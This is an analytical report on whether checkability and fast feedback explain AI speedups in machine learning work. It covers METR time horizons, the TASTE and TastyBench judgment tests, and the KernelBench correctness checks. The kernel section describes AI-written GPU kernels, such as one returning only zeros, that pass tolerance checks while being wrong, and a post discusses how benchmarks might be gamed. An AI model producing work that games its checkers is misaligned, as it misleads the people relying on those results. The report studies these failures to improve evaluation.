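# Cases that test whether checkability and fast feedback explain AI speedups in machine learning work

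## What does the verifiability account say, and what would count against it?

People who build machine learning systems now use AI for much of their own work, including writing code, running experiments and drafting text. How much it helps varies widely from task to task. The most common explanation, the verifiability account, is that AI helps most where results are easy to check and the verdict comes soon. Verifiability, or checkability, means how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a piece of work is right. A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, seeing the result and trying again, and its length is the wait for the result.

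Three jobs differ sharply in how easily results can be checked and how quickly feedback arrives. The first is speeding up GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs most large AI models. Engineers rewrite kernels to run faster without changing their answers. To test a new version, they run it on the same inputs as a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower version, and compare the outputs. This test takes seconds or minutes and requires no human judgment. An automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a result in this way is called a checker.

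Maintaining a code library means repairing and extending code that other programs rely on. The checker is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its behavior with what the maintainers expect. Test results arrive within minutes, but they don't show whether a change suits the library's design or whether the next maintainer will understand it. A human reviewer has to judge those, which may take days.

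Software can flag a misspelling or a missing reference in a paper, but it can't check what matters most, such as whether the argument holds. Readers have to judge that, and peer review takes months.

Each of these jobs is made up of several tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. The researchers split a task if AI might take over its parts at very different times. By that test, "writing a paper" splits into plotting results, tidying sentences and deciding what the results mean, which differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them. Calling a whole job easy or hard to check therefore averages over differences among its tasks.

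### Time saved and output gained

The change in completion time is the mean time a task takes with AI, divided by the mean time it takes without AI, minus one. A negative value means AI saves time. If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, the change is 45/60 − 1, or −25%. If it takes 75 minutes with AI, the change is +25%.

It is hard to get both means from comparable work, because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes one solution. Developers write down each task before they start it, a random draw determines whether they may use AI for it, and they record how long it takes. The draw stops them from saving AI for the tasks that suit it, but it cannot remove every selection effect, which is a bias that arises when the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. For example, the results could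 still be biased if only enthusiasts volunteered.

The estimate is rarely a plain ratio of two averages. Domenic Denicola, a programmer who took part in METR's first trial, explains that the researchers fitted a model to the logarithm of the completion times and included the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take. The forecasts serve as a measure of difficulty, so the result is less distorted if random assignment puts more hard tasks in one group. Using logarithms keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the estimate.

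A rise in output is a different quantity from a fall in time spent. If hours, the mix of tasks and quality all stayed the same, a change of −25% in time would mean a third more work in the same hours, but they seldom do. Some developers told METR that they took on different kinds of task when they had AI agents available, so a difference in time need not mean a difference in value. *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic's survey of its own staff, has separate questions about time and volume. It gives lines of code, documents and plots per unit of time as examples of volume, while noting that lines of code are not always a good proxy. In Anthropic's summary, staff reported a net fall in time spent and a larger net rise in output across almost all kinds of task. These are self-reports, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who saves an hour may spend it on a plot that nobody would otherwise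 have made, which raises output without shortening any existing task.

### The account as Karpathy and Wei state it

In *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that in the 1980s the best guide to which jobs computers would take over was whether a person could specify the work as a set of rules, as with typing and bookkeeping. Developers can train neural networks against an objective without writing rules, so he argues that "the new most predictive feature to look at is verifiability". A task is verifiable to the extent that an AI can practice it, which requires an environment that is resettable (one can start a new attempt), efficient (one can make many attempts) and rewardable (some automatic process scores each one). Willison (2025), a blogger on AI tools, quoted the passage on 16 November.

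Karpathy also says that skill at unverifiable tasks has to come from generalization from other training ("fingers crossed") or from weaker means such as imitation. On this view, creative and strategic work therefore lags behind math and code.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), reaches a similar place from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Wei's "verifier's law" has two parts. The more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it, and Wei calls the two "proportional". The other part is a forecast: AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve" and easy to check. Wei then lists five properties that make up verifiability:

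1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. One can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely (Wei's term is "low noise").
5. One can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only pass or fail them.

The terms "law" and "proportional" suggest more precision than the essay delivers, since it gives no scale for either quantity. Its list is still stricter than Karpathy's in one important respect. Karpathy's third condition requires an automatic reward but not a correct one, so a checker that routinely accepts wrong answers meets his "rewardable" condition but fails the essay's "low noise" condition.

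According to Wei, checking a program is quick with ample test cases and tedious without them. For some data-processing programs, following someone else's code and confirming that it works takes as long as writing it. Once someone has written test cases, every later attempt can be checked quickly. Verifying every statement in an essay, by contrast, may take longer than writing it. "Code is verifiable and prose is not" is therefore a fair first approximation to Wei's view, though it leaves out that code is verifiable because of the tests people have written for it.

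By the spring of 2026, Karpathy had amended the account. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), the edited transcript of a talk, attributes uneven AI ability to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". For example, models improved sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chess was equally checkable throughout, and Karpathy credits the improvement to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add.

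### Two routes from checking to speed

Checkability could help at two points, and it is worth keeping them apart.

One route is through training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and developers adjust it toward those that score well. People cannot grade that many attempts by hand, so an automatic checker has to. In a December 2025 passage that Willison reproduced, Karpathy called training against automatically verifiable rewards that year's major new stage in making language models. Karpathy wrote that models trained on math and code puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies. By the time people use such a model, it is already more skilled at the kinds of task its developers could score.

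The use route begins once the model is finished. A person, or an AI agent that can run programs and act on the results, produces a draft, checks it and tries again if it fails. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task and the human cost of verifying the result as separate curves. They observe that the first widely adopted AI products (chat, images, short pieces of code) were mostly ones whose output people could check in seconds. Anthropic's interviews with 53 of its engineers and researchers are consistent with this, as the staff often gave AI tasks that were easy to verify, low in stakes or boring.

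A task can be checkable in training but not in use. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, contrasts a coding task that comes with its own test cases, where one can check the problem at hand, with competition mathematics, where one can check answers only to related problems whose solutions are already known. Those known solutions are enough for training, but someone with a new problem still has to judge the model's answer unaided, even though they benefit from its skill. Coding can have the same gap, as when a model trained on thousands of small programs with thorough tests works in a library whose tests cover very little. Kim adds that an agent can build checks for parts of a problem while it works, so checkability in use depends partly on the agent.

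Whether a output can be checked in practice also depends on who is checking it. A commentary from the publisher O'Reilly discusses Karpathy's essay using the example of Tim Bray, who found many subtle errors in an AI-generated biography of himself. Nobody else would detect those errors, so the facts were verifiable only by asking Bray.

Karpathy and Wei state the account as a claim about what AI can learn to do, not about how much time a person saves by working with it. Karpathy says in the 2026 talk that people who are very good at directing coding agents can speed up by much more than a factor of ten, but he does not derive this from verifiability. Inferring a person's speedup from what AI can learn requires another step, which can be shown with a little algebra.

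### The break-even condition

Suppose that a person needs H minutes to do a task alone. Using AI costs c minutes, for instructing it and reviewing its output. The person accepts a share p of the outputs and redoes the rest by hand. Some accepted outputs are wrong. Such a false pass, a wrong result that the checker or the reviewer accepts, happens in a share q of all cases and costs L minutes later, when someone has to find and repair the damage. The expected time with AI is

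c + (1 − p)H + qL

which is less than H exactly when

c + qL < pH.

This is the break-even condition. It illustrates where each part of the account enters and is not an empirical result. Good training raises p, quick checking lowers c, and reliable checking lowers q. H, the time the person needs without AI, does not depend on checkability.

In a hypothetical comparison, a newcomer needs 60 minutes for a task and an expert needs 30. Both spend 20 minutes instructing and reviewing, and the task is equally checkable for both.

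| | Newcomer (H = 60) | Expert (H = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that must be acceptable, with c = 20 and no false passes | more than 1/3 | more than 2/3 |
| Change in completion time if half are acceptable | −17% | +17% |
| Share needed if 10% of outputs are false passes costing 120 minutes each | more than 53% | cannot gain |
| Share needed if better tests cut c to 6 minutes, with no false passes | more than 10% | more than 20% |

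At an acceptance rate of one half, the same tool on the same task speeds one person up and slows the other down by the same percentage. False passes make the result worse for both and remove any chance of a gain for the expert. In the last row, where checking takes little time, even the expert saves time with a fairly unreliable assistant, as the verifiability account predicts. Checkability therefore matters a good deal in this arithmetic, but it does not by itself determine whether the tool speeds people up or slows them down.

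The example simplifies by holding c and p constant across people. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that sessions with its model succeed more often when the user knows more about the subject, though the gap between intermediate and expert users is modest. The model also does more work per instruction for more knowledgeable users. Experts may therefore have a somewhat higher p and a lower c. If there are no false passes, p would have to double or c would have to halve to cancel a halving of H, or both could change by smaller amounts.

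A published calculation has nearly the same form. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, estimates the time for a professional who tries a model once, reviews the result and does the job by hand if the result falls short. The task took an expert 404 minutes on average, by the experts' own estimates, and the review took 109. A model with negligible running time therefore has to beat the human version in about 27% of cases to save time. GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times faster than the experts and won 39% of the comparisons. With review and rework included, the speedup was only 1.12 times, which cuts completion time by about 11%. GPT-4o won 12.5% and would have slowed the expert down. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which qL includes.

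If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, a person who retries until something passes spends c/p minutes on average. This is less than H when c < pH, which is the earlier condition without false passes. Retrying therefore increases both gains and losses without moving the threshold. In the benchmark, unlimited retries raise GPT-5's speedup factor from 1.12 to 1.39 and lower GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46. The threshold moves when each retry takes less time, and an automatic checker shortens retries because the person no longer has to read every failed draft.

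The term qL also complicates measurement. Timing stops when the person declares the task finished, but the time lost to a false pass comes later and may fall on someone else. Suppose that the newcomer accepts 60% of outputs and that 10% of all outputs are false passes, which take 120 minutes each to repair. The measured time is 44 minutes instead of 60, a change of −27%, but the change is only −7% when the later repairs are included.

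### What would count as an anomaly

An anomaly is a case where AI's measured effect on speed clearly differs from the effect one would expect from the task's checkability, judged without looking at how well AI did. The candidates are writing GPU kernels, writing papers, and experienced developers' work on code they know well.

An apparent anomaly can dissolve in four ways.

*Someone misjudged the checkability.* A task may have a checker that runs in a second and still be hard to verify, because the checker accepts wrong work. Under Wei's fourth property, such a task was never a good case for the account.

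*The speedup may have been measured wrongly.* Selection effects, self-reports, timing that stops too early, and treating output as a measure of time can each create a false gain or hide a real one.

*Another factor outweighed checkability.* The expert in the table is the simplest example. Karpathy's "labs care" is another, since developers may have trained hard on one checkable task and neglected a similar one. This defense is legitimate, but if every awkward case needs its own extra factor, the predictions come from those factors rather than from checkability.

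*The account made no prediction.* Wei's law is that AI will solve any task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. It does not imply that AI will fail at tasks that are hard to verify. It also sets no date, and any failure can be excused by saying the task was not possible to solve. Karpathy goes further and claims that unverifiable tasks lag behind, but a task may lag behind mathematics and still go much faster than it did before AI.

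A case that survives all four is evidence against the account, but one such case would not refute it, because the account describes a tendency. If people ranked a broad set of tasks by checkability in advance and the ranking barely matched where AI saved time, that would seriously undermine the account. It would also undermine the account if AI still failed, after years of intensive training by labs, at a task that people could do and that had all five of Wei's properties.

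### The danger of circularity

All of this assumes that one can judge a task's verifiability independently of AI's success at it. It is easy to conclude that a task must have been verifiable because AI did well, and count that as support, or to decide that it had hidden aspects no test could capture because AI did badly. Applied this way, the account fits every possible result, so it explains nothing. Karpathy's remark in the 2026 talk that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", even writing, with a council of AI judges, makes this mistake easier. He may well be right, but if so, verifiability has to be a matter of degree, and someone has to fix the degree for each task before seeing the results.

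People sometimes conclude in good faith that nobody can check a task, when in fact no model has yet produced anything worth checking. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives an example. Twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce one experiment from a well-known AI safety paper. In the experiment, two players reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that sees only six of them, and one of the players lies about which digit it is. The post counts how many of 14 requirements for a correct reproduction each attempt met. By this count, the models improved from GPT-3.5 onward. If the attempts are only marked pass or fail, almost every one before GPT-5 fails, and the ability seems to appear all at once. An observer in 2023 could reasonably have called the task unverifiable, because the early attempts were too far off for a checker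 to tell better ones from worse. But the task never changed, and the same list of requirements could have been used throughout. This is one task with three attempts per model, but it is enough to show that the mistake can happen.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores 17,951 tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations, on how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a physical body get zero. The rest are rated from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how the result is verified, how easily the setting can be simulated, and how soon and how finely feedback arrives. The ratings are averaged and rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Current AI performance on the task is not one of the eight properties, so a task can be scored without knowing how well AI already does it. The index disagrees with an older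 one, based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, about research, engineering and writing. Raters expect AI to save time on these tasks, but the output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate. This is a forecast by raters, not a measured speedup, but it suggests that the trouble with paper writing is not limited to machine learning.

The index is still partly circular. Language models assigned the scores, and they may have absorbed common opinion about where AI does well. The verification scale also gives credit for recent advances in using AI as a judge, so a task's score can rise because AI got better. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet tested the index against observed automation. The safest evidence of checkability comes from work done without AI: how much a check costs, how long it takes to get the answer, how often two competent reviewers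 disagree, and how often a fault later turns up in work that passed.

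## How well does checkability predict AI performance across many tasks?

The verifiability account looks strongest in comparisons of AI performance across many tasks. Models complete long tasks when a program can score the result, and they do worse when a person has to judge it. Much of the evidence comes from METR, which expresses AI ability as a time horizon.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the human length of the tasks that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at the same task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success depends on the logarithm of the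 task's length. One way to write it is

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. If h were two hours and b were 1, the model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and an agent that completes one is typically several times faster than a person. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

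The curve corresponds to p in the break-even condition, with a program deciding which outputs are acceptable. It leaves out c, the time for instruction and review. The human times are also longer than someone who already knows the project would need, because METR's contractors start each task with little context, as a new hire would. A horizon therefore can't be converted directly into time saved.

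*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. METR needed harder tasks to keep measuring. It had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of those took people eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable (METR, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's coverage. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates of how long people would need.

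METR's doubling time is more trustworthy than its time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

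Human time also measures difficulty for AI unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Dividing one horizon by another can therefore be a misleading way to compare two kinds of work.

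### Tasks that need judgment

METR's main suite can't test the verifiability account by itself, because METR chose tasks that a program can score. Testing the account also requires tasks of another kind for comparison, and the November update includes two that bear on AI research.

In one task, models design new AI evaluations, meaning tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers score the designs. There is no quick test of an evaluation's value, which usually becomes clear only after people have built it, tried it on several models and learned something from the results. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's own description, "borderline-useful", is slightly more favorable. By either description, the models did far worse than they did on software tasks.

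In the other, models score philosophical arguments, and they fell short of human performance. METR (2026) had used an exercise of this type, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in September when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The exercise draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. The same set of tests included a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Speedrun results can be compared by the time taken to reach a target, while the only standard for the arguments is what careful readers think of them.

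Both results are in the direction the account predicts, but they are not directly comparable with results on software tasks. Success on a software task means meeting a written specification, while success on the evaluation-design task means producing something specialists would want, and they might well reject most designs from human colleagues too. In the argument-scoring task, a model that disagrees with human raters loses marks even where the raters are wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was unsurprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

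### Faster progress at Anthropic

Two weeks before the update, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained on the index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Varying the method gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

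METR judged overall that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AECI tracks performance on verifiable tasks, and METR warned that it may not reflect broader and less defined work. Models could also have become overfitted to the benchmarks. Even if the factor of 1.9 is exactly right, testing whether verifiability explains the speedup also requires knowing how much progress has sped up on hard-to-check work, where the pace may have doubled as well or not changed at all.

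The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR states in the opening note of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

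A factor of two in benchmark progress would imply a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra is employed at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Suppose that the two matter equally, so that

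rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experimental compute).

With experimental compute unchanged, making research two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current speedup of labor is about tenfold, but this is very uncertain. Informal polls at Anthropic produced estimates as high as twelvefold, but METR gave them little weight because staff had answered without much thought.

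A tenfold speedup would be hard to reconcile with a strict version of the verifiability account. If all the work now takes a tenth of the time, the tasks that AI does not speed up can have made up at most a tenth of the original labor. Choosing research directions and interpreting odd results probably took more than that, so AI would have to be saving time on some hard-to-check work too. But this argument depends on Cotra's assumption that labor and compute matter equally, and on attributing nearly all of the acceleration to AI. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. The tenfold figure is a reason to look for speedups on hard-to-check work, but it is far from enough to establish that they exist.

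### Messier tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To examine the measure's limits, METR rated the longer tasks in its suite on 16 properties that make real-world work "messier" than a benchmark. Some of these concern checking, such as whether the task comes with a way to verify the work and whether the scoring is fully automatic. Others have little to do with it, such as whether resources are limited, whether the surroundings change while the agent works, whether a mistake can be undone and whether the situation is novel. Each property that applies adds one point to the task's messiness score.

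Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. None of the rated tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness. METR's researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so this evidence doesn't cover tasks that messy.

The checkability account predicts lower success on messier tasks, but the messiness score adds up 16 properties, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from checking. The similar rates of improvement fit the account less well. Developers can train models most easily on checkable tasks, so one might expect performance on those tasks to improve faster. METR's follow-up work on other subjects also found similar exponential trends at different levels.

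If two horizons double at the same rate, a gap between them amounts to a fixed delay. With a doubling time of d months, a kind of task whose horizon is k times shorter trails by

d × log₂(k) months.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap between two of them is a delay of about a year. One claim made in 2026 is that the time horizon on easily checked software tasks is at least 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. The size of this gap is best treated as a conjecture. If it is right and both horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, METR's suite trails the easily checked tasks by at least about 16 months.

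It would also mean that an automatic scorer is only part of what matters, because METR's suite has one. Another likely factor is whether the agent can run the check itself while it works. If a program scores only the finished work, the examiner learns whether the agent succeeded, but the agent can't use the score to correct its mistakes. An agent that can compare its output with a reference implementation every few seconds also gets fast feedback. This is the use route from the previous section, and it could produce a large gap between two sets of tasks that are equally easy to grade.

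METR's suite may also overstate how well AI does on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little trust, because they rely on extrapolation and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways besides checkability. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, AI is improving more slowly on hard-to-specify work inside these companies than on benchmark tasks, and the similar rates that METR found in 2025 may no longer hold.

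### Two tests of research judgment

Research taste is the ability to pick questions and experiments that will turn out to be worth the effort. Although it seems hard to check automatically, two benchmarks test models on it, one against the preferences of experienced researchers and the other against how fast papers gather citations.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The correct answer was the one that experienced researchers preferred. At first, the researchers' labels matched other researchers' judgments only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments reported with strong confidence. For the final benchmark of 92 proposal pairs, they estimate human agreement at 77%. The best model, Fable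 5, reached 60%.

The initial 53% is direct evidence of low checkability, independent of how well AI performs. Models still did badly on the final benchmark, even though filtering had limited it to the easier pairs, those on which researchers could agree with some confidence.

The scores are imprecise, though. Fable 5's 60% is about 55 correct answers out of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. A model that guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is at the top of the range expected from chance. It scored 48% when it spent little computation on each answer.

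The scoring in *TASTE* may also put the models at a disadvantage, because nobody carries out the proposals and the experts define the right answer. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, so part of the human lead may come from shared habits and opinions. Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5 made some of its errors by giving too much credit to proposals that closely answered a prompt shown alongside them. Different instructions might reduce that bias without making the proposals any easier to check. Another objection, raised in the LessWrong thread about *TASTE*, is that both people and models had too little time with each proposal.

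Models also did badly on *TastyBench*, where the standard is a number anyone can look up, the rate at which papers gather citations. A measurable outcome is evidently not enough for good performance, so the reliance on opinion can't be the whole difficulty. Citations arrive too slowly for a model to learn from them as it works, which would fit an account that stresses feedback as well as measurement. They also depend on fashion and reputation, and *TastyBench* itself questions whether citation rate is a good proxy for taste. Citations are a poor checker by Wei's fourth property, which requires a verdict to track real quality closely.

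In a cleaner test, researchers would carry out both projects in each pair of TASTE proposals and see whether the models or the experts had better predicted which was more useful. This would measure the predictions against outcomes instead of opinion, while keeping the same proposals and the single verdict. It would be expensive, and for safety research the participants would still have to agree on what "useful" means.

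Even a model that did well on such a test might not have good taste in general. In the LessWrong thread, one of the makers of *TASTE* is uncertain how well taste in verifiable settings will generalize to hard-to-verify ones. The commenter also argues that models would probably be much stronger already if training toward one hard-to-verify benchmark transferred very well. A model that learned to pick good experiments where results are easy to measure might therefore still be bad at choosing a safety agenda.

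### What comes along with checkability

All these comparisons are subject to confounding. Checkable tasks tend to have other properties that help AI, and any of those properties may explain a difference in AI performance between checkable and uncheckable tasks.

METR designed the tasks in its suite to be self-contained, well specified and automatically scorable, so that people and models would face a fair test. An agent that does well on them benefits from complete instructions, from needing no knowledge of past conversations, and perhaps from the scorer. Specification and checking are especially hard to separate, because whoever writes an automatic test must decide exactly what counts as success, and that decision makes the task clearer even if nobody runs the test.

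AI could succeed at checkable tasks much more often than at uncheckable ones even if checkability had no effect. Suppose that AI succeeds at 80% of well-specified tasks and 30% of vague ones, whether or not they are checkable. Suppose also that 90% of checkable tasks are well specified, compared with 20% of uncheckable ones. AI will then succeed at 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the checkable tasks and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of the others. Anyone who compared only those two rates would wrongly attribute the gap of 35 percentage points to checkability.

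The remedy is to compare checkable and uncheckable tasks that are equally well specified. In the example, the gap would vanish. This is difficult with real tasks because few have one property without the other. METR's messiness ratings help by recording the properties separately, but a total score combines them again.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's suite measures the work that AI companies concentrate on, particularly cybersecurity challenges and machine learning engineering. It adds that only 14 tasks then fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so solving one or two more could raise a model's time horizon substantially. A company could collect similar tasks and train on them. The post does not accuse companies of training on such tasks to improve their place on the chart, since they have other reasons to want models that are good at this work.

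Heavy training may be a rival explanation or part of the verifiability account, depending on why developers did it. If they train on a task because a program can score the attempts, checkability has its effect through training. Removing the contribution of this training route from a comparison would hide the effect that Karpathy and Wei describe. If developers train on a task because customers will pay for it, or because they do that work themselves, the explanation is commercial interest. Software work is both checkable and commercially attractive, so developers have both reasons to train on it.

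Varying an agent's access to a checker while keeping the task the same would avoid most of these problems. One could give an agent the same programming task with and without access to the tests, and grade both attempts by the same thorough standard. The difference in success would measure how much checking helps during use. METR found in follow-up work that performance dropped substantially when it scored agents' work holistically instead of by algorithm. The drop shows that an automatic score can overstate how good the work is, but it doesn't measure how much a checker helps agents, because their access to feedback stayed the same.

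## Why can GPU kernels pass automatic checks and still be wrong?

Automatic scores can also overstate the quality of GPU kernels, which look like an ideal case for the verifiability account. Everyone agrees on what a kernel should compute, a program can compare it with a trusted version in about a minute, and the kernels that pass can be ranked by speed. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark of kernel-writing tasks as "automatically verifiable". Later audits found many faulty kernels among those that automatic checks had accepted.

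### How KernelBench judges a kernel

KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 whole neural networks. Each task includes a reference implementation in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The model has to write a faster replacement that gives the same outputs. The benchmark evaluates the replacement in five steps.

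1. It compiles and loads the new code. Code that doesn't compile, or that crashes, fails.
2. It generates random inputs. The task fixes their shape (for a matrix, the number of rows and columns) and their number format, so only the values vary.
3. It runs the reference and the new code on the same inputs and compares the outputs number by number.
4. It repeats this until it has compared outputs for five sets of random values. The code has to pass every time.
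5. It times both programs over 100 runs each, after three warm-up runs. The speedup is the reference's mean time divided by the new code's, so a speedup of 2 means twice as fast.

The outputs don't have to match exactly. Computers round the results of most arithmetic on fractions, and a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order rounds differently. Reordering the work is one of the main ways to make a kernel fast, so demanding an exact match would rule out good kernels. If the reference gives y, the check accepts any output x for which

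|x − y| ≤ A + R·|y|,

where A is the absolute tolerance and R the relative tolerance. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, give 0.01 for both in the usual KernelBench setting. If the right answer is 100, anything within 1.01 of it passes.

Ouyang and colleagues settled on five sets of inputs after trying 100 AI-written kernels on both 5 and 100 sets. In both trials, the same 50 kernels passed every comparison, and the 19 that ran but returned wrong values failed every one. This is a good reason not to test more inputs of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the 50 kernels were correct, because the extra inputs had the same shape, format and range as the first five. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, no procedure can decide in general whether two programs agree on all inputs. A practical check can test only a sample of inputs, so it can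 miss any fault that appears only outside that sample.

### A kernel that returns only zeros

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose a task asks for the mean of the softmax of 1,000 numbers. The correct answer is always 1/1,000, or 0.001. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 0 has an error of 0.001, which is within the tolerance of 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01001. It passes all five comparisons and would pass any number of additional ones. It is also extremely fast because it skips the computation.

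The relative tolerance alone would catch this kernel, since it allows an error of only 0.00001. But the check still needs an absolute tolerance, because a relative tolerance allows no error when the right answer is exactly 0, and a correct kernel could then fail over harmless rounding. The absolute tolerance has to suit the size of the outputs, so no single value works for every task.

KernelBench contained tasks like this. When METR adapted the benchmark for its own tests, described in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), it removed 45 of the 250 tasks because their outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, barely changed when the inputs did, or were too uniform. One of METR's examples was the mean of a softmax. In *KernelBench v0.1*, a later version of the benchmark, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired faulty tasks where it could, but kept some odd-looking ones because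 real networks contain such operations.

### Untested shapes, formats and ranges

A GPU kernel typically works through data in blocks of a fixed size. If the data don't fill the last block, the kernel has to fill the empty slots with values that don't affect the result. Softmax takes the exponential of every number and divides each exponential by their total, so the right filler is minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a buggy kernel that uses 0 instead, whose exponential is 1. With three inputs, all 0, and a block of four, each output should be 1/3, but the empty slot adds 1 to the total and the kernel returns 1/4. With four inputs there is no empty slot and no error, so a benchmark that tests only one size that fills the block would miss the bug. In Sarkar's tests, the kernel failed none of the ten cases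 with regular sizes and six of the ten with awkward sizes.

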